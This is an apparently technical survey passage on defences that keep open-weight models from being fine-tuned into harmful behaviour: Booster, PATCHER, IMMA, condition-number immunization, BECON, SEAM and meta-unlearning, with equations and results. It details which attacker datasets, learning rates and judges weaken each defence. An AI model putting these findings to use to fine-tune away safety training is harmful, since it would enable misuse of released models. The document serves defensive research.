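$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\big(L_B(\theta) - L_B(\theta')\big), \qquad \theta' = \theta - r\,\frac{\nabla L_B(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_B(\theta)\|}$$

The expression in brackets is how much one harmful step reduces the harmful loss. The goal of MLAC is to keep the attacker's loss high, whereas the goal of Booster is to make it fall slowly.

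For a small step, the penalty is approximately $r\,\|\nabla L_B(\theta)\|$, so training favours parameters where the harmful loss is nearly flat. But the loss is also flat at the bottom of a valley, where the model is already good at giving harmful answers. In the one-parameter example, the penalty alone would pull $x$ towards the blocked optimum, and only the safety loss prevents this. The measurements by Huang and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Booster's harmful loss was relatively low before fine-tuning, but it fell much more slowly than that of a model with ordinary safety training.

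Booster also drops the second derivatives, which leaves three ordinary gradients per update:

$$\nabla L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\big(\nabla L_B(\theta) - \nabla L_B(\theta')\big)$$

The approximation is less of a problem here than in a long attack, because the difference between the two harmful gradients already measures how the gradient changes along the step, which is the curvature information the penalty needs. For small $r$, this difference is proportional to $r$, while the omitted part is proportional to $r^2$.

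In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA on 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful answers. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 8.3% of harmful requests, compared with 33.7% for a model given ordinary safety training, and both classified about 93% of the reviews correctly. The method's safety training took 1.86 hours and used 58 GB of memory, compared with 0.54 hours and 49 GB for ordinary safety training.

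Booster's protection weakened as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. With 2,500 examples, the unsafe share rose to 50.9%, compared with 75.3% for ordinary safety training. Booster hardly helped when the harmless part of the data consisted of general instructions instead of film reviews. The unsafe share was then 36.7%, compared with 40.7% for ordinary safety training.

Booster also needs careful tuning. With a step length of 0.1 the unsafe share was 8.3%, but with 0.5 it was 72.4%, far worse than with no penalty. However, the method needs little harmful data. Fifty examples brought the unsafe share down to 5.1%, while twenty left it at 54.0%.

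### AntiDote's generated attacks

AntiDote, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2025), trains a separate network to produce the attacks. According to the PATCHER paper, the method alternates between training this *hypernetwork* (a network that outputs parameters for another network) to generate harmful LoRA updates and training the language model to withstand them.

LoRA makes this feasible because its updates are small. For a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA update of rank 16 has the form

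$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. A network can plausibly generate that many numbers for each matrix, and a trained generator doesn't need a new fine-tuning run for every attack. But the defender must keep training the generator as the language model changes, and a full fine-tuning run can make changes that no update of low rank can match. The PATCHER paper counts AntiDote among the defences designed mainly for attacks that train a small number of parameters.

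### PATCHER's reusable attack

PATCHER runs long attacks but gets many updates out of each one. The main version repeats the following cycle 15 times:

1. It copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps.
2. It subtracts the original parameters from the attacked ones. The difference, $\delta$, is the *attack vector*.
3. It goes back to the original model and trains it for 1,000 steps on safe answers to harmful requests, adding the same $\delta$ to the parameters each time it measures the loss after an attack.

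With $L_{\text{safe}}$ for the cross-entropy on safe answers, the loss in the last step is

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = m\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-m)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

One term of the loss keeps the model safe after the attack, and the other keeps it safe at release. The researchers set $m$ to 0.5 because the model sometimes produced incoherent text when they trained it on the attacked parameters alone. The loss never rewards a high error on harmful answers, so it avoids the instability of a negated loss. The simulated attacker's loss on harmful answers still ended up higher than with ordinary safety training.

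PATCHER uses 4,500 attack steps in total for its 15,000 defence updates. Running a new 300-step attack for each update would take 4.5 million attack steps, 1,000 times as many.

Like TAR, PATCHER treats the attack vector $\delta$ as constant when it computes the gradient, but it also reuses $\delta$ after the model's parameters have changed. The earlier bound for PATCHER covers the error from ignoring how $\delta$ depends on the starting parameters and from simulating too few steps. A second proposition in the PATCHER paper bounds the extra error from reusing an outdated $\delta$, assuming attacks of equal length. For a fixed attack length and number of reuses, this extra error is proportional to the square of the learning rate, whereas the error from ignoring the dependence on the starting parameters is proportional to the learning rate.

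Reuse can still add error, and the upper bound on that extra error grows with the number of reuses $k$. The ratio of this bound to the bound on the existing error is about $\eta M_+ k$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $M_+$ bounds the curvature of the loss on safe answers. With PATCHER's learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 1,000 reuses, the ratio is 0.01 times the curvature bound, so it stays small only if the curvature, which the paper does not measure, is moderate.

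The experiments suggest that reusing each vector 1,000 times already weakens the defense. After a standard attack, the model complied with 8.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when PATCHER reused each vector 200 times, 11.0% with 500 reuses and 18.2% with 1,000.

A parallel version runs attack and defence on separate GPUs, and the defence uses attacked models that are a few cycles old so that it never has to wait for new ones. This cut training time by 31% with almost no change on AdvBench, but compliance on BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests, rose from 18.1% to 26.1%.

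### PATCHER's dependence on the attack data

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B and an attacker who trains all the parameters for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. The simulated attacks used harmful answers from BeaverTails. The test attacker's harmful examples came either from a separate part of BeaverTails or from one of two other datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Toxic-DPO. The last three columns give the percentage of AdvBench requests that each model complied with after the attack.

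| Method | Training time (hours) | GPU memory (GB) | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 | 35 | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54 | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 2.50 | 71 | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44 | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

PATCHER outperformed ordinary safety training by 37.8 percentage points when the real and simulated attackers used the same dataset. When the real attacker used Toxic-DPO instead, the lead was 4.7 points, which is no larger than the variation between runs. The PKU-SafeRLHF result falls between these two, but it is less independent than it looks because overlapping groups of researchers created that dataset and BeaverTails.

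The defence still gave some protection on Toxic-DPO. PATCHER complied with 57.3% of the requests in HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful requests, compared with 71.1% for the ordinary model. But the attacker chooses the data, and switching to Toxic-DPO would remove most of the protection against requests like those in AdvBench.

TAR's poor results in this comparison are weak evidence against it. The PATCHER researchers gave TAR's blocking loss a weight of 4 and used batches of 4 examples, while the TAR researchers had used a weight of 0.1 and batches of 64 for refusal. The PATCHER researchers ran out of memory while training TAR on Llama-3-8B, so they tested the TAR researchers' released model instead. After the BeaverTails attack, that model complied with 80.8% of AdvBench requests, compared with 90.7% for ordinary safety training and 56.4% for PATCHER.

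The size of PATCHER's lead also depends on which language model judges whether answers are harmful. The main results use Qwen3-Max. With that judge, PATCHER led ordinary safety training by about 30 percentage points on the BeaverTails attack, averaged over three sets of requests. When the researchers repeated the evaluation with four other judges, PATCHER still came first each time, but its average lead was only 3.3 to 5.7 points.

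The simulated attacks also all used the same training settings, AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. When the researchers attacked with five times that rate, compliance on AdvBench rose to 72.0%, compared with 90.0% for ordinary safety training. They suggest simulating attackers with other learning rates and optimisers, which would use up some of the computation saved by reusing the attack vector.

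## Keeping the model able to learn other tasks

An open-weight model is useful partly because people can fine-tune it for purposes its developer never had in mind. Blocking one task can damage this ability without affecting ordinary test scores, so a developer has two separate things to preserve. *Answer quality* is how well the model does a wanted task as released. *Learnability* is how well it does a wanted task after an honest user has fine-tuned it on that task. With $\theta_0$ for the original parameters, $\theta$ for the protected ones, $\phi$ for the user's fine-tuning procedure and $L_N$ for the loss on a new wanted task, the two requirements are

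$$L_W(\theta) \approx L_W(\theta_0), \qquad L_N(\phi(\theta)) \approx L_N(\phi(\theta_0))$$

Deng and colleagues' intactness goal covers only answer quality, and the retain losses of SOPHON and TAR act only on the model as released. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to learn other tasks as a separate requirement, called benign adaptability.

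A model's skill at the wanted task doesn't guarantee that it can learn other tasks, or vice versa. A constant output could satisfy the wanted task for Pope's network, but the network couldn't learn any curve. A MAML starting point can have the opposite problem, performing poorly on every task until someone trains it.

Henderson and colleagues draw the same distinction and say their MLAC experiments explore only the quality of predictions. Their one fine-tuning test on a wanted task used professions. This favoured MLAC because it had already trained on professions directly. Finding, without data from a wanted task, a blocked starting point that is still easy to train on that task remained an open problem.

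### Rehearsing honest fine-tuning too

A direct way to preserve learnability is to simulate honest users as well as attackers. With $g$ for the good tasks and $b$ for the bad ones, the symmetric objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_g L_g\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_g(\theta)\big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_b L_b\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_b(\theta)\big)$$

The first sum is MAML's original objective and the second is the reversed one. For each update, the algorithm trains one copy of the model on a good task and another on a bad task. It then moves $\theta$ down the gradient of the first copy's loss and up the gradient of the second's. Training on the good tasks takes extra computation, and it preserves the model's ability to learn a task only if that task resembles the good ones in the collection.

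The symmetric objective also doesn't measure how well the model performs the wanted task at release. In the one-parameter example, blocking moved $x$ to $-0.95$ and raised the wanted loss at release to 0.448. Ten steps of training on the wanted task would lower that loss to about 0.054, and the objective includes only this later value. A developer who also wants good performance at release therefore needs a third term, $L_W(\theta)$, for the wanted loss of the model as released.

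MIT students tried a version of the symmetric objective in a 2023 project. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five wanted classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) and five blocked ones (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). Their simulated attacker replaced the network's final layer and trained only the new layer on pictures from the blocked classes.

They compared the symmetric objective with an existing method for removing knowledge and with a method of their own. Their method trained the network to output large negative numbers for blocked pictures. A ReLU layer turns those numbers into zeros, so the final layer has nothing to learn from. This deliberately disables the network on blocked inputs, which may have happened by accident in some of SOPHON's networks.

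The attacker learned something from the blocked pictures against all three methods. Against the students' own method, the attacker's accuracy stayed at around 40% or below, compared with 20% from guessing among five classes. Both new methods kept higher accuracy on the wanted classes than the knowledge-removal method did.

The project's evidence is limited. The attacker never retrained the earlier layers and used only one optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default for Adam, so a better-tuned attack might have recovered more. For the wanted skills, the students measured only the released model's accuracy, so they didn't test whether the symmetric objective preserves learnability, which is its main purpose.

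### IMMA and image generators

Researchers working on image generators call this kind of blocking *model immunization*. *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) aims to stop people from fine-tuning a text-to-image model to copy an artist's style or bring back content that the developer had removed. Whoever releases the model applies IMMA, whereas earlier tools such as Glaze require each artist to alter their own pictures so that models learn badly from them.

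With $\psi$ for the parameters that the attacker trains, the objective is

$$\max_\theta L_B(\theta, \psi^*), \qquad \psi^* = \arg\min_\psi L_B(\theta, \psi)$$

The two levels use different pictures of the blocked concept. In practice, each round goes like this:

1. The simulated attacker takes one training step on the first batch of pictures, continuing from where it stopped in the previous round.
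2. If this step changed parameters of the image generator itself, the algorithm copies the new values into the generator.
3. The defender raises the loss on the second batch by changing only the *cross-attention* layers, which connect the words of the prompt to the picture.

The objective has no retain loss. Restricting the changes to a few layers and simulating the attack both limit the damage somewhat. When Zheng and Yeh raised the blocked loss directly without simulating an attack, the model produced poor pictures even after fine-tuning on a different concept.

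The experiments used three fine-tuning methods: LoRA, Textual Inversion and DreamBooth. Textual Inversion leaves the model unchanged and learns only a new word for the prompt. DreamBooth also introduces a new word, but trains part of the model to connect it with the user's pictures.

In the clearest test, the starting models were versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, from which an existing method had erased one kind of object. An image classifier then checked whether the generated pictures showed the object in the prompt. The averages over ten erased objects were:

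| | Correct pictures (%) |
|---|---|
| Erased object, before fine-tuning | 1.3 |
| Erased object, after LoRA without IMMA | 45.5 |
| Erased object, after LoRA with IMMA | 2.2 |
| Nine other objects, without IMMA | 70.6 |
| Nine other objects, with IMMA | 49.3 |

Without IMMA, LoRA needed only three passes over the training pictures to bring the objects back. IMMA almost completely prevented this, but the other objects lost 21.3 percentage points, which Zheng and Yeh acknowledge as a limitation. The loss was 7.3 points when IMMA blocked French horns and 38.3 when it blocked garbage trucks.

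Those figures measure answer quality. To test learnability, Zheng and Yeh immunized models against one personal object, such as a particular wooden pot, and then fine-tuned them on others. Let $s_o$ be the similarity between pictures of another object from the fine-tuned models with and without IMMA, and $s_b$ the same similarity for the blocked object. Their score is

$$\frac{s_o - s_b}{s_o}$$

The score was positive for all ten objects and all three fine-tuning methods, so IMMA changed what the model learned about the blocked object more than what it learned about others. But the score doesn't measure how well the model learned the others. Similarities of 1.0 for the other object and 0.6 for the blocked one give a score of 40%, but so do 0.5 and 0.3, where the pictures of the other object have also changed a lot.

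A released model may need to block many concepts at once. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) simulates one attack per concept, merges the attacked copies into a single model and then raises that model's loss on all the concepts. For the layers that read the prompt, the merging step fits weights to reproduce each copy's output on its own concept while staying close to the original model on a set of other concepts. The method, MIMA, blocked groups of two or three concepts better than simple extensions of IMMA in most comparisons.

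Li and colleagues re-tested both methods and found that the protection weakened considerably when the attacker used different pictures, prompts or learning rates from those in the simulated attack. The damage to other concepts affects every user, even when an attacker bypasses the block.

### Slowing the attacker with the condition number

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* builds learnability into its definition of an immunized model. It measures how slowly an attacker can train a linear layer on the frozen network's features by the *condition number* of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss:

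$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values of the Hessian, which for these losses are its largest and smallest curvatures. A loss with curvatures 1 and 100 shows why a large ratio slows training:

$$L(u, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(u^2 + 100v^2\big)$$

A gradient step at learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies $u$ by $1 - \alpha$ and $v$ by $1 - 100\alpha$. At rates above 0.02, $v$ overshoots by more each step and training diverges. The steep direction, $v$, therefore limits the learning rate, which slows progress along the flat direction, $u$. At a rate of 0.01, $v$ reaches 0 in one step, but $u$ shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. Even the best constant rate, about 0.0198, takes 231 steps. If both curvatures were 1, a single step at rate 1 would reach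 the minimum.

The general result behind the method, with $w_t$ for the linear layer after $t$ steps and $w^*$ for its best value, is

$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

This is an upper bound on the remaining distance, so training can be slow when $\kappa$ is large, but it isn't always. In the example, the bound allows for 917 steps, but 459 are enough.

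The loss can also fall much faster than the distance, and an attacker might be satisfied with a low loss. Starting from $u = v = 1$, one step at rate 0.01 reduces the loss from 50.5 to 0.49, because nearly all of the initial loss came from the steep direction.

### How one network can be slow on one task and fast on another

For a linear feature extractor $\theta$ and a squared-error loss, the Hessian has a simple form, up to a constant factor:

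$$H(\theta) = \theta^\top K \theta, \qquad K = X^\top X$$

$X$ contains the inputs, one example per row, so $K$ describes how much the data vary in each direction. Suppose that in two directions, $K$ has values of 1 and 1 for the blocked data and 100 and 1 for the wanted data. A feature extractor that stretches the second direction tenfold multiplies its value by 100. The blocked task then has curvatures 1 and 100, as in the example above, so its condition number rises from 1 to 100. The wanted task has curvatures 100 and 100, so its condition number falls from 100 to 1.

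If the two datasets had the same $K$, every feature extractor would give them the same condition number. The formula doesn't include the blocked task's labels, so a developer who used this method to slow the learning of race from a set of face photographs would slow the learning of age from the same photographs just as much.

The paper's definition requires that the blocked task become much harder to learn than from the raw inputs, that the wanted task become no harder, and that performance on the wanted task stay about the same. The training objective has one term for each requirement, with weights omitted here:

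$$\min_\theta \; R_{\text{ill}}\big(H_B(\theta)\big) + R_{\text{well}}\big(H_W(\theta)\big) + L_W(\theta)$$

With $\overline{\sigma^2}$ for the average squared singular value, the two new terms are

$$R_{\text{well}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma_{\max}^2 - \overline{\sigma^2}\big), \qquad R_{\text{ill}} = \frac{2}{\overline{\sigma^2} - \sigma_{\min}^2}$$

$R_{\text{well}}$ is zero when all the curvatures are equal, and $R_{\text{ill}}$ becomes small when the smallest curvature is far below the rest. The paper proves that a small enough step on $R_{\text{ill}}$ alone raises the condition number of the blocked task, and that a small enough step on $R_{\text{well}}$ alone lowers the condition number of the wanted task. The proof adjusts each step for the spread of the data. It also assumes that the smallest singular value is unique for $R_{\text{ill}}$ and that the largest is unique for $R_{\text{well}}$.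 Training combines both terms with the ordinary loss, and the paper acknowledges that the guarantees may not hold for the combination.

The table shows how many times larger or smaller immunization made each condition number. The baseline is the raw inputs for the linear models and the same network before immunization for the deep networks. Cars contains photographs of car models, and Country211 contains photographs sorted by country. ResNet18 and ViT are common designs for image classifiers.

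| Model and blocked data | Blocked task | Wanted task | Wanted accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | 18.9 | 0.053 | – |
| Linear, handwritten digits | 6.3 | 0.15 | – |
| ResNet18, Cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2, 62.4 |
| ResNet18, Country211 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2, 65.0 |
| ViT, Cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8, 82.8 |
| ViT, Country211 | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8, 83.2 |

Results on the house-price data show why the wanted task needs its own term. Training with $R_{\text{ill}}$ alone made the blocked task's condition number 90 times larger, but it also made the wanted task's condition number 72 times larger.

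The effects were smaller for deep networks, where the proofs don't apply. ResNet18 lost 5.9 points of accuracy when the blocked data were Cars. The condition-number terms may not be the cause, since three other methods in the same comparison also ended with accuracy between 63% and 64%, and two of those failed to immunize the network.

The definition covers other tasks in general, but these experiments include only one, the task the network was already trained on. A low condition number on that task is weak evidence that it would also be low on a third dataset.

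### The same idea in language models

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* adapts the approach to language models with a method called BECON. The paper argues that a defender also needs a small gradient on harmful data near the released parameters, so that the early steps of an attack achieve little. In the two-curvature example, starting at $u = 1$, $v = 0$ gives a gradient of size 1 instead of about 100, and the loss falls by only 2% per step.

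BECON therefore combines terms that enlarge the condition number with a penalty, much like Booster's, on the improvement from one harmful step. Computing the Hessian of a large model takes too much computation, so the method divides each batch of harmful examples into smaller groups and computes a gradient for each. It uses the largest squared gradient length in place of $\sigma_{\max}$ and the smallest in place of $\sigma_{\min}$.

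Most of the protection came from the one-step penalty. In a test where a customer mixed harmful examples into mathematics training data, the share of harmful answers was 23.9% with ordinary safety training. It fell to 20.1% with the condition-number terms alone, 10.4% with the penalty alone and 3.7% with both. According to the paper, BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

BECON's tests on Llama-2-7B measure answer quality and learnability separately. The first four rows give accuracy as released, and the last three give accuracy after fine-tuning on the task:

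| Test | Unprotected model (%) | BECON (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.7 | 45.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 38.9 | 42.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.3 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 59.0 | 55.3 |
| SST-2 (film reviews), fine-tuned | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| AG News (news topics), fine-tuned | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), fine-tuned | 18.2 | 16.0 |

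The model lost some skill at school science but became easier to train on news topics, so both kinds of test were needed. Whether BECON's 16.0% on mathematics is a loss depends on which model it is compared with. It is lower than the unprotected model's 18.2%, but higher than the 12.2% that a model with ordinary safety training reached after fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data. A developer who would have done safety training anyway could count this as a gain.

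### Finding collateral damage

To detect lost learnability, a developer has to fine-tune the protected model on tasks left out of its protective training. The original model should go through the same fine-tuning, and so should a randomly initialised network if training one is affordable. With $M$ for the score each reaches, the share of the benefit of pretraining that an honest user still gets is

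$$\frac{M_{\text{protected}} - M_{\text{scratch}}}{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{scratch}}}$$

If the three models reached 80%, 85% and 60% (invented numbers), the user would keep 20 of the original 25 points, or 80%.

Condition-number methods are designed to delay learning, and scores at the end of training may not show that delay. The developer should therefore also compare how many steps and examples each model needs to reach a given score. Running the test once with common default settings and once with tuned ones is useful because a protected model that learns well only after a long search for the right learning rate has become less useful to most people.

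Unrelated tasks, such as the film reviews and news topics used for BECON, can reveal general damage to the network's ability to learn. They are unlikely to reveal damage to its ability to learn wanted tasks that share inputs or knowledge with the blocked one. To check for this, a developer could fine-tune the model on related tasks, such as recognising age in faces after blocking race recognition, or introductory virology and questions about vaccines after blocking hazardous biology.

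Comparing the results for near and distant tasks helps show which skills the block has damaged. If the model learns a film-review task at normal speed but learns to predict age from faces as slowly as it learns to predict race, the block affects face tasks in general. Deng and colleagues expected their divergence-from-uniform loss to have this effect, and the Hessian formula predicts it for condition-number immunization of a linear model. The developer then has to either accept the loss of the neighbouring skills or repeat the training with some of them included among the good tasks.

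## Making the model fail when it is trained on the blocked task

The methods described so far try to stop an attacker from teaching the model the blocked task. Another approach makes harmful training damage the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a model too broken to be useful. *A Few Steps Further* calls this *self-destruction*. Henderson and colleagues had already called models trained with MLAC self-destructing, although MLAC only tries to keep the model from improving on the blocked task.

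With $L_G$ for the loss on ordinary text, $\phi_B$ for fine-tuning on the blocked task and $\phi_N$ for fine-tuning on a harmless one, the developer wants

$$L_G(\phi_B(\theta)) \gg L_G(\theta), \qquad L_G(\phi_N(\theta)) \approx L_G(\theta)$$

Neither condition limits how far the blocked loss $L_B$ may fall.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *CTRAP*, based on a test of two methods that remove harmful knowledge. They fine-tuned treated versions of Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples. Both versions started with a higher loss on harmful answers than an untreated model, but the difference had almost vanished after 400 steps. They argue that the treatments left the model's general ability to learn intact, and that this ability was enough to relearn the harmful behaviour. They conclude that a defence should take that ability away from the attacker.

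### Opposing gradients

Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of its harmful loss is $(1, 0)$ and the gradient of its ordinary loss is $(-0.8, 0.6)$. An attacker who takes a step of 0.1 against the harmful gradient moves the parameters by $(-0.1, 0)$. To first order, each loss changes by the product of its gradient and this movement:

$$\Delta L_B \approx 1 \times (-0.1) = -0.1, \qquad \Delta L_G \approx (-0.8)(-0.1) + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.08$$

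The step makes the model better at the harmful task and worse at everything else. If the ordinary gradient were $(0.8, 0.6)$, the same step would instead lower the ordinary loss by 0.08.

The angle between the two gradients decides which of these happens. Its cosine is

$$c = \frac{g_B \cdot g_G}{\|g_B\|\,\|g_G\|}$$

where $g_B$ and $g_G$ are the harmful and ordinary gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, −1 when they are exactly opposed and −0.8 in the example.

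Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, presented SEAM, a method that trains a language model to make $c$ as low as possible. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{ul}} + \alpha L_{\text{ref}} + \beta c$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$. The unlearning term, $L_{\text{ul}}$, rewards a high loss on harmful answers, which lengthens the attack. Without it, a short attack might succeed before much damage had built up. SEAM applies a logarithm to the harmful loss here, so the push weakens as that loss grows.

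The refusal term, $L_{\text{ref}}$, is the ordinary loss on refusals that GPT-4o wrote for 4,000 harmful prompts. It also has to preserve the model's other skills, because SEAM has no retain loss on ordinary text and uses its 4,000 ordinary examples only to compute $g_G$. Wang and colleagues found that the refusals preserved general ability better than an ordinary retain loss, and that without them the model did little better than guessing.

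### Avoiding second derivatives

Lowering $c$ means changing the direction of gradients, which involves second derivatives. With $u_B$ and $u_G$ for the two gradients scaled to length 1, and $H_B$ and $H_G$ for the matrices of second derivatives, the gradient of $c$ is

$$\nabla c = \frac{H_B\, d_B}{\|g_B\|} + \frac{H_G\, d_G}{\|g_G\|}, \qquad d_B = u_G - c\,u_B, \quad d_G = u_B - c\,u_G$$

The vector $d_B$ is the part of the ordinary gradient's direction that is perpendicular to the harmful gradient. In the example, it is $(0, 0.6)$.

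SEAM never builds the matrices. It estimates each product from the change in a gradient over a very short distance $\varepsilon$:

$$H_B\, d_B \approx \frac{g_B(\theta + \varepsilon d_B) - g_B(\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The algorithm does the same for $H_G\, d_G$, so the term needs four ordinary gradients, two at the current parameters and two close by. The error is at most about

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(\frac{\rho_B}{\|g_B\|} + \frac{\rho_G}{\|g_G\|}\right)$$

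where $\rho_B$ and $\rho_G$ bound how quickly the curvature of each loss changes. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces this bound, but if it is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the gradients. Wang and colleagues used 0.001. Values of $10^{-6}$, or of 0.01 and above, either damaged the released model or weakened the collapse. Training took about three times as long as without the opposing-gradient term.

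SEAM's formula makes the gradients oppose each other only at the model's current parameters, without simulating an attack. Whether they stay opposed as an attacker's training changes those parameters has to be tested by experiment.

### SEAM under attack

In the main experiment, the attacker fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-2-7B for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails that were not used in SEAM's training. Harmfulness is the average score, out of 100, that a classifier gave the model's answers to harmful prompts. Ability is the average percentage on four public tests, including MMLU. Each result after an attack is the average of 20 runs.

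| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, undefended | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0 | 3.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

In the published examples, the model still refused harmful requests in fluent English after a weak attack with a learning rate of 0.00005. After a stronger attack, at 0.0001, it produced strings of common words and punctuation, and its ability score was close to chance, about 25%. Harmfulness is near zero in the last two rows because the output was gibberish, which contains no harmful advice.

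Whether the model collapsed under strong attack depended on $\beta$, the weight on the opposing gradients. When Wang and colleagues cut $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.0001, the attack at 0.0001 produced a model with a harmfulness of 67.5 and an ability of 47.3%. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the model collapsed again.

Training Llama-2-7B for longer at a low learning rate did not get round the block. At a learning rate of one millionth, harmfulness had reached 6.3 and ability had fallen to 45.5% after 2,500 steps. After 12,500 steps, harmfulness was 9.9 and ability was 39.2%. The model had collapsed by 50,000 steps.

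Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 while ability stays above 30%. They conclude that attackers face a choice between a harmless model and a useless one, but three of their own results cross both lines:

| Model and attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters, rate 0.0001 | 77.4 | 17.5 | 40.4 |
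| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, rate 0.00005 | 78.0 | 12.6 | 35.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, types of harm absent from SEAM's training, rate 0.00002 | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7 |

In all three, SEAM still reduced harmfulness by more than half. But the attacked models kept some general ability, and in the last case nearly all of it. SEAM also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's ability by 6.3 points before any attack, compared with less than one point for Llama-2-7B.

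The researchers also tried to repair a collapsed model by training it for 50 passes over 10,000 ordinary examples, harmful examples or a mixture. Its ability rose from 24.5% to at most 25.8%. An attacker has little reason to attempt this repair, however, because a collapse wastes only one run. The downloaded file is still intact, so the attacker can start again with other settings.

### Damaging related concepts in image generators

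*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had already applied the same idea to image generators. A developer can remove a concept such as nudity from Stable Diffusion, but fine-tuning quickly brings it back, partly because the model retains related concepts such as skin. The paper's method is meant to damage those related concepts when the model relearns the removed one.

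They keep the loss of an existing removal method and add a second objective. Let $L_F$ be the usual noise-prediction loss on pictures of the removed concept, $L_R$ the loss on pictures the model should still be able to make, and $\theta'$ the parameters after simulated fine-tuning on the removed concept. The added objective is

$$L_{\text{meta}} = -L_F(\theta') - \zeta\,\big[L_R(\theta') - L_R(\theta)\big]$$

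Minimising it keeps the loss on the removed concept high after the attack and makes the attack raise the loss on the other pictures. The weight $\zeta$ sets how much this damage counts. For one simulated step of size $\tau$, the objective is approximately

$$L_{\text{meta}} \approx -L_F(\theta) + \tau\,\|\nabla L_F(\theta)\|^2 + \tau\zeta\,\nabla L_F(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_R(\theta)$$

The middle term shrinks the attacker's gradient, much as Booster does. The last term pushes the two gradients toward opposite directions, as SEAM does, but unlike SEAM's cosine, it depends on their lengths as well as their directions. The algorithm differentiates exactly through the simulated fine-tuning instead of using this approximation.

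Gao and colleagues added the objective to six removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used prompts from a collection meant to produce inappropriate pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector found nudity, averaged over the six methods. The original model's figure was 97.2%.

| | Removal only | With the added objective |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.6 | 0.9 |
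| After 50 steps on nude pictures | 27.3 | 11.0 |
| After 100 steps | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| After 300 steps | 39.6 | 28.9 |
| After 300 steps on harmless pictures | 14.8 | 5.0 |

The objective slowed relearning, but its advantage shrank from 16.3 percentage points after 50 steps to 10.7 after 300. Simulating three or five steps during training instead of one gave slightly worse protection in the one case tested.

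There is some evidence of the intended damage. After one training step on nude pictures, a protected model's pictures for the word "woman" had no human features. Recognisable women returned over the next eleven steps, though the pictures stayed poor. This suggests a difficulty with damaging closely related concepts. Pictures of naked women also show what women look like, so the attacker's data can repair the damage.

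The method also blocked SpongeBob, Snoopy and the styles of two painters in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, models that had undergone ordinary removal could reproduce them again, but the protected models could not. Gao and colleagues show these results only as example pictures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

### Collapsing to a single word

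The CTRAP method specifies what the broken model should do. After harmful training, it should output the word "error" over and over, whatever the user writes. With $e$ for that token, $x$ for a prompt from ordinary dialogue and $y$ for its normal answer, the collapse loss is

$$L_{\text{col}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \ln p_\theta(e \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

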